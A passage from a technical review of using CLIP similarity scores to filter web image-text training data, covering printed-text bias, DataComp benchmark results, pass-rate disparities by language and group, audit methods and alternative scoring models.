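In several of the high-scoring moments in the children's videos, a parent was reading a picture book aloud and the words were visible on the page. CLIP can recognize printed words, and words that match the caption raise the score even if nothing else in the picture matches.

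Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *T-MARS*, labelled 500 pairs from LAION by hand to find out how common this is.

| What matches the caption | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The visible content, with no text in the image | 46.7% |
| The visible content, with unrelated text in the image | 9.8% |
| Both the visible content and the printed text | 19.1% |
| Only the printed text | 20.7% |
| Nothing | 3.7% |

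Printed text overlaps with the caption in nearly 40% of the pairs. The sample had 500 pairs, so the true share could be about 4 percentage points higher or lower. Many of the pairs in which only the text matches the caption are book covers. A book's title is a correct caption for its cover, so these aren't ordinary false accepts. But their high scores don't show that CLIP recognizes anything apart from the letters, and a new model trained on them mainly learns to recognize text.

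Maini and colleagues measured this effect by adding different kinds of image-caption pairs to a small training set. Pairs in which only the printed text matched the caption lowered the trained model's accuracy at recognizing objects about as much as mislabelled pairs did. Pairs in which the visible content matched the caption raised accuracy by a similar amount whether the image contained matching text, unrelated text or no text. They concluded that a filter should remove pairs that match only through printed text, without removing every image that contains text.

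### Masking the text or flipping the image

The T-MARS filter first finds the areas of text in each image, without reading the text. It fills each area with the average color of the surrounding pixels, then computes the CLIP score of the masked image with the original caption. In the standard version, it discards the lowest-scoring half of the pairs. The new model is trained on the original images from the remaining pairs, not the masked ones.

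On the 500 labelled pairs, the filter removed 95 of the 103 in which only the text in the image matched the caption. It also removed 50 of the 96 in which both the text and the visible content matched, and 76 of the 234 with matching content and no text. Masking solves the problem of text, but the masked image's score still has CLIP's other weaknesses.

The filter nevertheless improved training. On DataComp's pool of 128 million pairs, a model trained on the pairs it selected reached 33.0% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 27.3% for a model trained on the top 30% by ordinary CLIP score. The paper's abstract reports a gain of 6.5 points, which comes from combining T-MARS with a second filter. On 64 million pairs from LAION-400M, a dataset already filtered by CLIP score, selecting the top half by CLIP score lowered accuracy from 26.3% to 25.7%, while selecting half with T-MARS raised it to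 32.5%.

Yu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *The Devil is in the Details*, flip each image from left to right before scoring it, which takes less compute than using a text detector. A mirrored dog still looks like a dog, but OpenAI's CLIP models didn't train on mirrored images and are bad at reading mirrored words. The method may therefore fail with a scoring model whose training included flipped images.

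An image with the caption "sten sandell trio - face of tokyo" scored 0.415 with ViT-L/14 before flipping and 0.173 after. The score for a cruise ship's deck plan fell from 0.401 to 0.079. Yu and colleagues discarded pairs with a flipped score below 0.19. When they kept 40% of the pairs or less, selecting by the flipped score gave better training data than selecting by the original score, most clearly at 10% and 20%. They trained only one model for each point in this comparison, so small differences may be due to chance.

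### How much of the score comes from text

In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) ran a text-reading program on nearly two billion LAION images. It found text in 54.6% of them. In about a third of all images, the text shared at least one word with the caption, which the paper calls a "parrot caption". Overall, 15.4% of caption words also appeared in the image, compared with 6.2% in CC12M, whose makers, unlike LAION's, didn't use CLIP to select the data. This difference would be expected if CLIP filtering favors images containing words from their captions, although the two collections also differ in other ways.

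They then painted over the text and recomputed the scores with OpenAI's ViT-B/32. As a control, they painted over similar areas at positions copied from other images.

| Images | Average CLIP score |
|---|---|
| Without text | 0.322 |
| With text | 0.336 |
| With text, random areas painted over | 0.326 |
| With text, all text painted over | 0.297 |

Painting over any part of an image lowers the score a little, so the fairest estimate of the text's effect is the difference between the last two rows, 0.029. In DataComp's pool, raising the cutoff by about that much, from 0.300 to 0.325, halves the number of pairs that pass. But some images scored higher without their text, for example when it was a watermark or a name on a bag, so unrelated text can also cause false rejects.

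Lin and colleagues also selected groups of 3 million pairs by how much the score fell when they removed the text from the images, and trained a model on each group.

| Fall in score without text | Average original score | ImageNet accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 (the score rose) | 0.319 | 18.1% |
| 0 or more | 0.339 | 12.6% |
| 0.1 or more | 0.351 | 4.1% |
| 0.2 or more | 0.360 | 1.7% |
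| 0.3 or more | 0.376 | 0.9% |

The groups with the highest CLIP scores were the worst training data. Training on 3 million random pairs gave 20.4%. Training on images that contained text but shared no words with their captions gave 19.3%, so the damage comes from captions that repeat words in the image, not from the text itself.

Removing these pairs is a drawback if the new model needs to read text in images. Lin and colleagues trained BLIP models on 3 million pairs and tested them on questions about text in images. The model trained on images with text answered 19.1% correctly, while the one trained on images without text answered 13.7%. On ordinary questions about images, the model trained without text did better, with 71.2% correct compared with 68.9%. Yu and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they added 1.6 million images with digits to their filtered data. Accuracy on digits rose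 from 12.2% to 30.4%, but ImageNet accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

### Printed labels and rare names

Printed text matters most for names that CLIP doesn't connect with any appearance. Lin and colleagues printed single words on plain backgrounds and scored each image against the same word as its caption. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 gave an average score of 0.317, well above LAION's cutoff of 0.28. A version of CLIP trained on LAION's data averaged 0.368. Both models gave slightly higher scores to the less common words, perhaps because these tend to be longer. All the words came from the 400,000 most frequent in the captions, so the result may not hold for the rarest names.

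CLIP can give a high score to a name it has hardly learned if the name is legible in the picture. A photograph of a pinned beetle may pass a filter based on CLIP scores because a card with its Latin name is in view, while a better photograph of the same species without a card fails. A photograph of the wrong beetle beside that card may also pass. Researchers who study how well CLIP scores rare species should first check their pictures for labels, because a high score may reflect the text on the label rather than the species' appearance.

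Masking or flipping the image shows how much the score depends on the label card. A large drop doesn't mean the caption is wrong, since museum labels are usually right. But a filter that uses only the new score would probably discard the labelled beetle along with the unlabelled one, because the card was the only part of the picture that CLIP could match to the beetle's name.

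## What a CLIP filter keeps and discards

Adding or removing one beetle photograph makes no difference to a dataset, but a CLIP filter applies the same score to billions of image-text pairs, and models trained on the filtered dataset learn nothing from the pairs it discards. Dataset builders accept this loss because filtering makes the trained models much better on standard tests.

### The case for filtering

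DataComp provides the best evidence because Gadre and colleagues varied only the filter, while the type of model and the number of training examples stayed the same. If a filter keeps a quarter of the pool, the model sees each remaining pair four times instead of once, so training isn't any shorter. The pools range from 12.8 million pairs, which take 4 hours of training on one GPU, to 12.8 billion, which take 81 hours on 512 GPUs. The table shows results for the pool of 128 million.

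| Filter | Pairs kept | ImageNet | Matching images and captions | Average of 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 128 million | 17.6% | 21.9% | 25.8% |
| Simple rules | 30 million | 22.6% | 25.1% | 28.5% |
| Images similar to ImageNet's | 29 million | 26.8% | 25.6% | 31.2% |
| Top 30% by CLIP score | 38 million | 27.3% | 25.1% | 32.8% |
| Similar images and CLIP score | 14 million | 29.7% | 23.1% | 32.8% |

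The simple rules keep English captions above a minimum length and remove small or very elongated images. They give about half the ImageNet gain of filtering by CLIP score. For matching images and captions, filtering by CLIP score did no better than the rules on this pool, and slightly worse on the pool of 1.28 billion pairs (46.6% against 48.0%). When Gadre and colleagues selected pairs at random, larger selections always gave better models, so having less data isn't an advantage in itself.

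Later filters perform far better than the plain CLIP cutoff, and Shechter and Carmon reached 40.1% on ImageNet at this scale. The pool has also shrunk as websites removed their images. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* used a pool with only 99.6 million of the 128 million pairs, and training on all 99.6 million gave 16.6% on ImageNet, compared with 17.6% for the full pool. For the smallest pool, *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* reports 8.77 million recoverable pairs out of 12.8 million. A one-point difference between papers from different years may therefore come entirely from the smaller pool and not from their filters.

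Most of the 38 tests, including ImageNet and its variants, cover common categories such as cars, pets, flowers and handwritten digits. A few cover specialist subjects such as satellite images and tissue slides. If a filter removes nearly all the data on one specialist subject, and accuracy on the only test of that subject falls by 10 points, the average across the 38 tests falls by only 0.26 points. If a concept appears in none of the tests, the average would not reveal its loss.

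Gadre and colleagues found that a model's ImageNet accuracy has a 0.99 correlation with its average over all the tests. For some individual tests, however, the correlation is negative. Some newer filters select for common categories even more directly. *InfCLIP*, for example, ranks each pair by its estimated benefit for recognizing ImageNet pictures.

### Pass rates in CommonPool

To examine which pairs a CLIP filter keeps, Hong and colleagues applied DataComp's filter, with ViT-L/14 and the cutoff that keeps 30% of pairs, to the pool of 12.8 million pairs. They then compared groups by pass rate, the share of a group's pairs that the filter keeps. The pool contains no information about the people in the pictures, so they had to infer it.

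| Inferred attribute | Method | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Identity mentioned in the text | keyword search | texts in the pool |
| Gender and age | Amazon's face analysis software | 11,000 images with one face |
| Gender and race | similarity to labelled portraits, using CLIP embeddings | the same 11,000 images |
| Language | language detection software | 100,000 texts |
| Country | ending of the web address | 12.8 million pairs |
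| Country | location of the web server | 770,000 pairs |

The clearest difference was between languages. English made up 35.5% of the texts, and 48% of the English pairs passed. Since 30% of all pairs pass, the rate for the other languages together must be about 20%. A group's share of the filtered data is its original share multiplied by its pass rate and divided by the overall pass rate. For English this gives

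35.5% × 0.48 / 0.30 = 57%.

The filter therefore turns a pool that is about one-third English into a dataset that is more than half English. Spanish, Dutch, French, Catalan, German and Portuguese had the next highest pass rates. Among languages with at least 100 texts in the sample, rarer ones tended to have lower pass rates. Hong and colleagues call this pattern "exclusion amplification" because groups that are already scarce lose a larger share of their pairs.

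Pairs from Western countries also passed more often, whether Hong and colleagues identified the country by web address or by server location. News sites from the United States and Britain had much higher pass rates than other news sites. The regional gap was smaller when they looked only at English texts. Some non-Western countries then had high pass rates, but many still had low ones. Language seems to explain much of the regional difference, though probably not all of it.

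Differences between groups of people were smaller. The face analysis software classified 42% more single-face images as male than as female before filtering, and 64% more after. This corresponds to pass rates of about 29% for images classified as male and 25% for those classified as female. The method based on labelled portraits gave 28% (847 of 3,070) and 25% (608 of 2,444), but with these sample sizes the true difference could be anywhere from about half a percentage point to 5 points. Among people under 20, images classified as female passed more often than those classified as male.

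The filter didn't always discard a larger share of faces from smaller groups. About two-thirds of the faces were labelled White, yet these passed less often than faces labelled Latino or Black. The Asian group had the lowest pass rate. These labels are rough. On labelled test portraits, the method used to assign them was right 91% of the time overall but only 65% for Latino women. The labels may also share errors with the filter because they come from CLIP's own embeddings.

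Searching the texts gave different results from analyzing the faces. The filter kept 61% of texts containing "woman" or "women", twice the overall rate. Texts containing terms such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender" passed much less often than those containing other identity terms. Hong and colleagues also found that some words passed more often when the text mentioned a particular gender, such as "queen" and "girl" with women, and "technology" and "career" with men.

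Pass rates also varied widely by type of website. Stock photo sites had the highest, 20 percentage points above the next category. Many online shops also did well, as did a marketplace for teaching materials, perhaps partly because its pictures are often worksheets full of printed words.

### Biased scores or poor captions?

A group's low pass rate doesn't prove that the CLIP score is biased, because the group's captions may be worse. The audit can't distinguish between these two explanations. The table uses an invented example to show how either could produce the pass rates of 48% for English and 20% for other languages. The example assumes that 5% of mismatched pairs pass in every case.

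| Explanation | Group | Pairs that match | Matching pairs that pass | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer captions | English | 61% | 75% | 48% |
| | Other languages | 21% | 75% | 20% |
| Biased score | English | 50% | 91% | 48% |
| | Other languages | 50% | 35% | 20% |

In the first case, the filter treats correct captions in all languages alike. In the second, it discards 9% of correct English captions and 65% of correct captions in other languages. Hong and colleagues didn't check how many pairs in each group really match, which would show which case is closer to the truth. They acknowledge that some groups' pictures may come from websites with better alt-text, but say this is infeasible to assess across the whole pool.

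When a CLIP filter discards a non-English caption, there is good reason to suspect that the score is wrong. OpenAI trained CLIP mostly on English text, so the text encoder may poorly represent even a perfect caption in Turkish or Japanese.

The explanation is less certain for faces and for English texts from different countries. A stock photo agency might caption a portrait "smiling woman in a kitchen", while a family blog might use a file name. If pictures of older women come from blogs more often than from agencies, they would pass the filter less often even if CLIP scored every pair accurately. Hong and colleagues argue that the differences matter whatever the cause, because the filtered data contains fewer pictures of the group. But the remedy depends on the cause, with better captions needed if the alt-text is poor and a different score if the score is biased.

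### False captions above the cutoff

Pass rates also don't show whether the captions that pass are true. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) tested LAION-400M's cutoff of 0.3 on two well-known photographs, using captions they wrote to show what can go wrong. The examples therefore don't measure how often it does.

| Photograph | Caption | CLIP score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
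| Astronaut Eileen Collins | "a portrait of an astronaut with the American flag" | 0.28 | discarded |
| Astronaut Eileen Collins | "a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit", with the same flag | 0.31 | kept |
| Barack Obama | a former president of the United States | below 0.3 | discarded |
| Barack Obama | an "illegal president" born in Kenya | above 0.3 | kept |

Birhane and colleagues attribute the astronaut result to gender bias in CLIP. That may be right, but the demeaning caption also mentions a smile and an orange suit, both visible in the picture. A fairer test would compare it with "a smiling astronaut in an orange jumpsuit". If that caption scored higher than the housewife version, the extra detail could explain the original result.

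The Obama example may have a different cause. The false claim about his birthplace circulated widely online, and it concerns only one president, while "a former president" fits dozens of people. Both facts would raise even an ideal model's score for the claim, so better training on the same web pages might not help.

Schuhmann and colleagues cited these examples when they released LAION-5B. They acknowledged that the dataset inherits CLIP's "flaws and model biases" and that filtering by cosine similarity might make those biases worse. They also expected their small scoring model to keep some poor pairs and remove some good ones. They recommended LAION-5B for academic research only, but Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, was trained on subsets of it.

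A CLIP filter can keep offensive material, because an offensive caption can match an offensive picture. Birhane and colleagues searched LAION-400M for captions containing "Latina" and found 37,769. In 28% of these, the caption or web address also contained a word from a short list of mostly sexual terms. This figure overstates the problem somewhat, since the list included "hot" and "adult". Hong and colleagues found that 25% of pairs from sites classified as pornographic, violent or extremist passed the CLIP filter, not far below the 30% of all pairs that passed.

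### Does a filter pass its weaknesses on?

Birhane and colleagues call using CLIP to select training data for CLIP-like models "data-incest." The worry is that a model that hasn't learned a rare concept gives low scores to pictures of it, so the filter discards most of them. The next model is then trained on few examples and doesn't learn the concept either. If someone uses that model as the next filter, the problem repeats.

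Suppose a pool contains 1,000 correctly captioned pictures of a rare beetle, and the filter keeps 10% of them but 30% of all pairs. The new dataset then has 100 pictures of the beetle, instead of the 300 it would have at the average pass rate. In models trained on LAION-400M, accuracy rises by roughly 6 points for each tenfold increase in examples, so having a third as many would lower accuracy by about 3 points. This estimate assumes that the trend also holds when a filter removes the examples, which nobody has shown.

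The loss doesn't necessarily grow with each round of filtering. If the next filter works on a new collection from the web, that collection still has its full share of beetle pictures. The filter would discard more of them than the first one did only if its model were worse at recognizing the beetle.

The large public models don't show such a decline. The DataComp filter that produced the best dataset used OpenAI's ViT-L/14. A model of the same size trained on that dataset beat OpenAI's on ImageNet and, by almost 18 points, on Udandarao and colleagues' test of rare concepts. A new model can therefore be far better at rare concepts than the model that selected its data, but this doesn't show that filtering helped. The new model was trained on 1.4 billion pairs and OpenAI's on 400 million, and an unfiltered or better filtered dataset might have given better results.

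Schuhmann and colleagues compared models trained on 400 million image-text pairs each. The table shows results for ViT-L/14 models trained on OpenAI's data and on LAION-400M.

| Test | OpenAI's data | LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.6% | 72.8% |
| Car models | 77.9% | 89.6% |
| Aircraft models | 31.8% | 25.0% |
| Country where a photo was taken | 31.9% | 23.0% |

We wouldn't expect the large improvement on cars if a filter simply passed on its weaknesses. The lower results for aircraft and countries would fit that idea, but OpenAI and LAION collected their data differently, so the filter may not be responsible. With the smaller ViT-B/32, the model trained on LAION-400M also did worse than OpenAI's on aircraft (16.7% against 19.6%). Training on the larger LAION-2B raised the aircraft score to 23.1%, even though LAION had also filtered that dataset with CLIP.

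Repeated filtering can also improve a model's average results. Nicolicioiu and colleagues found this when a model selected its own training data several times, a process they describe as self-improvement. The model could still get worse on some rare concepts even as its average improves.

### Training with and without the filter

A proper test would train the same model on filtered and unfiltered data from one pool. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) did this at Google DeepMind in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*. From 100 billion image-text pairs, they made three English datasets of 5 billion pairs each: one filtered with OpenAI's ViT-L/14, one filtered with a classifier they had trained to recognize matching pairs, and one sampled at random.

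Of the three datasets, the CLIP-filtered one gave the best results on tests described as Western-centric, such as ImageNet and COCO. On other tests, particularly those with pictures from many parts of the world, both filtered datasets gave worse results than the random sample. The datasets had the same language and size, so neither explains the difference. This is the best direct evidence that a CLIP filter can improve results on the usual benchmarks while making a model worse at something else. The other filter had the same effect, so the problem isn't specific to CLIP.

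Some tests of cultural diversity measure whether a model knows the names of unusual things, but others require it to identify where a photograph was taken, which it might guess from buildings or street signs. The two kinds of test gave different results when Wang and colleagues increased their unfiltered data from 10 to 100 billion pairs without training for longer. Here are the gains for their largest model.

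| Test | Gain from more varied data |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.7 points |
| Guessing the country of household photographs | 5.4 points |
| Naming the objects in household photographs | 1.2 points |
| Naming landmarks | 1.3 points |

Most of the improvement was in recognizing places. Performance on naming objects and landmarks improved only slightly more than performance on ImageNet. If the losses from filtering follow the same pattern, they are weaker evidence about rare names than the phrase "cultural diversity" suggests.

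Filtering by language alone can have a similar effect. *FineVision* (2025), which describes a large open training dataset, cites a 2024 experiment by Pouget and colleagues in which keeping only English pairs improved results on Western-centric benchmarks but reduced the model's cultural understanding and its performance for poorer groups. A CLIP filter that raises the share of English from 36% to 57% also favors English, but less strongly.

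There seems to be no published experiment that trains models on filtered and unfiltered data and reports accuracy by how often each concept occurs. Hong and colleagues measured what the filter discards, and Wang and colleagues measured a loss on pictures from different regions. It is still an inference that models trained on filtered data are worse at the rare concepts the filter discarded. The inference is plausible because fewer examples usually mean lower accuracy. But a filter also removes wrong captions, and for some rare names a few correct examples may be more useful than many mixed with errors.

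Some indirect evidence comes from methods that deliberately keep rare material. Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tail*, break each image down into visual features, such as an object, a texture or a type of background. They then choose images so that the following sum is as large as possible:

Σ_c ln(1 + total strength of feature c in the selected images).

The first image with a feature at strength 1 adds ln 2, or 0.69, while the thousandth adds only 0.001. The method therefore favors features that the selection still lacks. It also scores images higher when they resemble others, so that isolated outliers don't dominate the selection.

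Each selection from CC12M was tested by training a CLIP model on it. For comparison, a model trained on all of CC12M scored 32.4% on ImageNet and 51.1% at finding the right caption in Flickr30K.

| Selection | ImageNet, 10% kept | ImageNet, 30% kept | Flickr30K, 10% kept | Flickr30K, 30% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.6% | 12.9% | 3.8% | 17.2% |
| Highest CLIP scores | 3.2% | 15.2% | 3.9% | 14.7% |
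| Rare features favored | 6.4% | 16.6% | 3.7% | 24.7% |

With 30% of CC12M, selecting by CLIP score gave better results than random selection on ImageNet but worse results at finding captions. Favoring rare features beat both methods on the two tests. CC12M is already fairly clean, so a CLIP score has fewer bad captions to remove than it would in a raw pool. These results are averages too, but they suggest that a selection can keep more unusual material without lowering scores on the usual benchmarks.

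A CLIP filter can also be one of several filtering steps. In *Effective Pruning of Web-Scale Datasets Based on Complexity of Concept Clusters*, Abbas, Rusak and colleagues (2024) worked with DataComp's pool of 128 million pairs. They first removed near-duplicates, then kept the half with the highest CLIP scores, a looser cutoff than DataComp's top 30%. Finally, they grouped similar images and removed more from the crowded groups than from the sparse ones.

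A model trained on the remaining 19.2 million pairs reached 33.4% on ImageNet and averaged 34.5% over the 38 tests. The ordinary CLIP filter gave 27.3% and 32.8% with twice as many pairs. Removing duplicates probably accounts for part of the gain, so the comparison doesn't show how much the sparse groups contributed.

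## Testing a filter and repairing it

Someone has to look at the pairs a filter discarded to tell whether they were any good, because neither a benchmark average nor a group's pass rate shows this. Labeling a few hundred pairs is enough to reveal a large problem, and the same labels can later show whether a repair has worked.

### An audit in five steps

1. Split the data by how common the named thing is, by field, and by type of caption (a bare name, a short description, a text with "no" or "without", a machine-written paragraph). If the scoring model's training captions are public, count how often each name occurs in them. Otherwise, use a proxy such as the number of Wikipedia editions with an article about the thing.
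2. From each group, draw random pairs on both sides of the cutoff and have informed people label them without seeing the score.
3. For each group, calculate the share of matching pairs that the filter discards (false rejects) and the share of mismatched pairs that it keeps (false accepts).
4. Score the same pairs in a second way that doesn't rely on the cosine between an image and a text.
5. Choose a repair for the groups that need one, and test it on labelled pairs set aside for that purpose.

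People who check only the pairs that passed the filter will find false accepts but miss false rejects, which are the more likely error for rare names.

Labellers need enough information to judge a pair. In the Chinese encyclopedia study described earlier, five annotators who saw only an image and a name accepted so many wrong pairs that they made the results worse. A reference photograph and a sentence of description may be enough to judge a picture of a beetle, but judging a chest X-ray takes a radiologist. Labellers should also be able to answer "can't tell" and to mark a text as true but not descriptive, because such texts need a different repair from false ones.

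Having experts review only the doubtful cases saves expensive time. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) do this for medical question answering in *Uncertainty-Driven Expert Control*. They measure how evenly a model's probability is spread over possible next words, and pass an answer to an expert only when the spread is wide. This is a good way to find and correct errors, but it can't show how common they are, because the doubtful cases aren't a random sample.

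Some errors, such as two swapped colors, are too rare in a random sample to measure. An auditor can create them by editing correct captions, but the wording alone can reveal which captions were edited. Li, Liu and colleagues, in *Removing Distributional Discrepancies in Captions Improves Image-Text Alignment*, had GPT-4 write wrong versions of COCO captions and trained a classifier to spot them without seeing the pictures. It was right 75.9% of the time, partly because GPT-4 often replaced "giraffe" with "elephant". After they removed the 30% of captions that were easiest to spot, a newly trained classifier was right only 56.4% of the time. The same check is worth running on any set of artificial errors before the set is used to compare scores.

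### A worked example

Suppose a collection has 10,000 pairs, of which 7,000 match. Rare things appear in 350 of the matching pairs. The filter keeps 80% of the common matches and 30% of the rare ones. All of these numbers are invented, as are the numbers of mismatched pairs.

| Group | Kept: matching | Kept: mismatched | Discarded: matching | Discarded: mismatched | Share of matches kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
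| Common | 5,320 | 265 | 1,330 | 2,385 | 80% |
| Rare | 105 | 70 | 245 | 280 | 30% |
| All | 5,425 | 335 | 1,575 | 2,665 | 77.5% |

The overall figure of 77.5% is so close to the figure for common things that the problem is easy to miss. But rare things fall from 5% of the matching pairs to 1.9% of those kept (105 of 5,425). Wrong pairs that the filter keeps are also easy to miss, because they make up only 6% of all kept pairs, compared with 40% of the kept pairs about rare things.

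An auditor has to estimate these numbers. Suppose the auditor labels 100 pairs from each of the rare group's two piles and finds 60 matches in the kept sample and 47 in the discarded sample. The kept pile has 175 pairs and the discarded pile 525, so the estimates are 0.60 × 175 = 105 matches kept and 0.47 × 525 ≈ 247 matches lost. The filter therefore keeps about 30% of the group's matching pairs (105 of 352).

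How far off could this be? For a share p estimated from n random labels, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

With 100 labels and a share near one half, the margin of error is 1.96 × 0.05, or about ten percentage points. When the margins for both piles are included, the estimated share of rare matches that the filter keeps is between about 24% and 35%, far below 80%. But 100 labels are too few to distinguish a share of 80% from one of 75%, and halving the margin requires four times as many labels.

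A very strict filter needs more careful testing. Suppose it keeps a tenth of a group, nine out of ten kept pairs match, and only 2 of 100 labelled pairs from the discarded pile do. The true share of matches in the discarded pile could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 7%. Because that pile is nine times as large as the kept one, the filter may be keeping anywhere from 59% to 95% of all matches. It helps to divide the discarded pile into bands by score, label more pairs in the band just below the cutoff, where matches are most likely, and weight each band by its size.

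### A separate cutoff for each group

The easiest repair is to give the rare group a lower cutoff. This requires the labels and a rule that assigns each pair to a group by the words in its caption, but no new model. LAION did something similar when it used a cutoff of 0.26 for languages other than English, though with a different scoring model.

In the example, a lower cutoff for rare pairs might keep 70% of the rare matches and half of the rare mismatches. The filter would then keep 245 correct rare pairs instead of 105, and their share of all kept matches would recover to 4.4%. It would also keep 105 more wrong pairs. Lowering the cutoff for the whole collection would let in many more wrong pairs, because most mismatches are in the common group.

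Lowering the cutoff for a group works only if its matching pairs tend to score higher than its mismatched ones. A name like "Bucovina Shepherd Dog" barely changes the score of a dog picture, so a lower cutoff would mostly admit other dogs along with the right one. If the share of correct pairs among the labeled examples is about the same at every score, the filter needs information other than the similarity score.

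### Comparing a caption with a caption

Mahmoud, Elhoushi and colleagues (2023), in *Sieve*, avoid comparing an image with a text at all. BLIP, used here as a captioning model, writes eight short captions for each image. A small language model trained to recognize sentences with similar meanings turns these captions and the alt-text into vectors. The score is the highest cosine between the alt-text and any of the eight:

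Sieve score = max_j cos(S(caption_j), S(alt-text)).

Before this step, they delete phrases such as "a picture of". With those words left in, "a picture of a cat" scored higher with "a picture of a happy dog" (0.52) than with "an animal" (0.47). After the deletion, "an animal" correctly scored higher (0.57, against 0.39 for the happy dog).

The Sieve paper shows two mismatched pairs that CLIP scored too high. CLIP gave a score of 0.30 to the text "The Best Places to Stay in Kaikoura, New Zealand" with a picture that BLIP described as "a living room with a large window and a couch". It gave 0.31 to a news text about a closed road in Pennsylvania with a picture of what BLIP called a construction site. The pairs' Sieve scores were only 0.12 and 0.21. CLIP also scored a matching pair too low, giving 0.23 to "A view of the interior pool" with a picture of an indoor swimming pool. LAION's cutoff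 of 0.28 would keep the two mismatched pairs and discard the matching one.

The living room may well be in Kaikoura, so that caption could be true, but it doesn't describe what is in view. Besides correcting CLIP's mistakes, Sieve therefore also selects texts that name visible things and rejects those that give a place or an occasion.

Here are the results on two of DataComp's pools. The combined score is the unweighted average of the two scores, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

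| Pool and filter | ImageNet | Matching images and captions | Average of 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 million, CLIP score | 27.3% | 25.1% | 32.8% |
| 128 million, Sieve | 29.4% | 28.9% | 34.6% |
| 128 million, both | 30.3% | 27.8% | 35.4% |
| 1.28 billion, CLIP score | 57.8% | 46.6% | 52.9% |
| 1.28 billion, Sieve | 57.3% | 52.0% | 52.3% |
| 1.28 billion, both | 59.7% | 51.1% | 54.6% |

On the larger pool, Sieve alone was slightly worse than the CLIP score on average, though much better for matching images with captions. Combining the two scores gave the best average at both pool sizes, which suggests their errors differ. Models trained on Sieve's selection were weaker at reading text in images and at guessing the country where a photograph was taken. Both weaknesses would make sense if Sieve removes captions that repeat printed words or give locations.

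The filter's performance depends mostly on its component models. When Mahmoud and colleagues replaced the sentence model with CLIP's own text encoder, the average on the smaller pool fell from 34.0% to 25.9%, about the same as with no filter. They also tried a captioning model trained on 115 million additional web pairs from LAION. It writes better captions but was a worse filter at the same cutoff (33.1%), just as unfiltered training data had made CLIP models worse filters. Writing eight captions per image also takes more computing than producing a single CLIP embedding.

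Sieve's score for a rare name depends on two models. BLIP will probably describe an otterhound as a brown dog, so the sentence model has to rate "otterhound" as similar to "dog". If it does, a correctly labelled otterhound may pass where CLIP would have discarded it. But a bloodhound labelled "otterhound" would pass too, because BLIP would caption both images in much the same way.

### Asking whether the text fits

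Unlike CLIP, a model that processes the image and text together can check the text against parts of the image. BLIP and BLIP-2 do this with a matching head, an extra output that classifies an image-text pair as matching or not.

The matching head is better than CLIP at choosing between captions. Li and colleagues report that on SugarCrepe, when the wrong caption swaps two parts of the right one, BLIP-2's head was correct 84% of the time and the larger OpenAI CLIP model 61%. This does not mean the head judges single image-caption pairs reliably. Li and colleagues also tested it on prompts about attributes, counts and positions, with one correct and one incorrect generated picture for each. Each cell gives the head's accuracy on correct pictures, then on incorrect ones.

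| Score | Attributes | Counting | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, best possible cutoff | 52% / 74% | 68% / 48% | 18% / 88% |
| BLIP-2 matching head | 100% / 16% | 96% / 10% | 100% / 2% |
| LLaVA-1.5, yes or no | 98% / 44% | 96% / 28% | 98% / 16% |
| LLaVA-1.5, fine-tuned | 90% / 66% | 86% / 56% | 76% / 86% |

The matching head accepted nearly every pair. This test is hard because the incorrect pictures usually contain all the right objects, and the head would reject far more pairs if the captions were unrelated to the pictures. But the test shows that a built-in "match" decision is no safer than a borrowed CLIP cutoff. Anyone who filters with a matching head should use its score instead of that decision, and set the cutoff using labeled pairs.

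*Leveraging Image-Text Similarity and Caption Modification for the DataComp Challenge* (2023), an entry to that year's DataComp competition, compared filtering by similarity scores from several models, including CLIP. The best selection was the top 35% as scored by a BLIP-2 model fine-tuned on COCO.

LLaVA-1.5, in the last two rows, is a multimodal language model. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, turned the answers of such models into a score called VQAScore. They put the text into a fixed question and read off the probability that the model would begin its answer with "Yes":

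VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, "Does this figure show '{text}'? Please answer yes or no.").

Li and colleagues use almost the same question but compare only the model's values for "Yes" and "No". If these are 2.0 and 1.0, the score is e² / (e² + e¹) = 0.73. Both methods produce a number that can rank pairs, which a plain yes or no can't do.

On Winoground, the word-order test, LLaVA-1.5 scored 34% on the strict group measure, compared with 8% for CLIP. Fine-tuning on the hard wrong captions described above raised LLaVA's score to 47% and made the model much better at rejecting incorrect pictures.

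Some older methods split a caption into several questions and count the correct answers. This shows which part of a caption failed, but the splitting can go wrong. Lin, Pathak and colleagues give the example "someone talks on the phone happily while another person sits angrily", from which one such method generated the question "is the someone happy?"

No single score is best for every kind of caption. *CARINOX* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 scores with human ratings of generated pictures, separately for colors, shapes, positions, counts and other categories. CLIPScore was never among the best. The four most consistent scores included VQAScore, which uses questions about the picture, but also HPS and ImageReward, which instead learn from people's preferences between pictures. ImageReward did worst on the biomedical pairs used to test RefineNet, so a score that works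 well on generated pictures doesn't necessarily work well in every field.

All of these scores may also favor familiar-looking pictures. Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026), in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, built 45,400 pairs of pictures to test this. One prompt describes an animal by a pond, with a single small branch behind it. The correct picture shows a cockroach and one branch, while the wrong one shows a cat and gets the branch wrong. Embedding scores, question-based scores and language-model judges often ranked the picture of the familiar animal higher, while people were more likely to choose the correct picture. The prompts use general words like "animal", so the study doesn't test rare names, but a score with this bias could undervalue a correct picture just because its subject is unusual.

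### Small language models as filters

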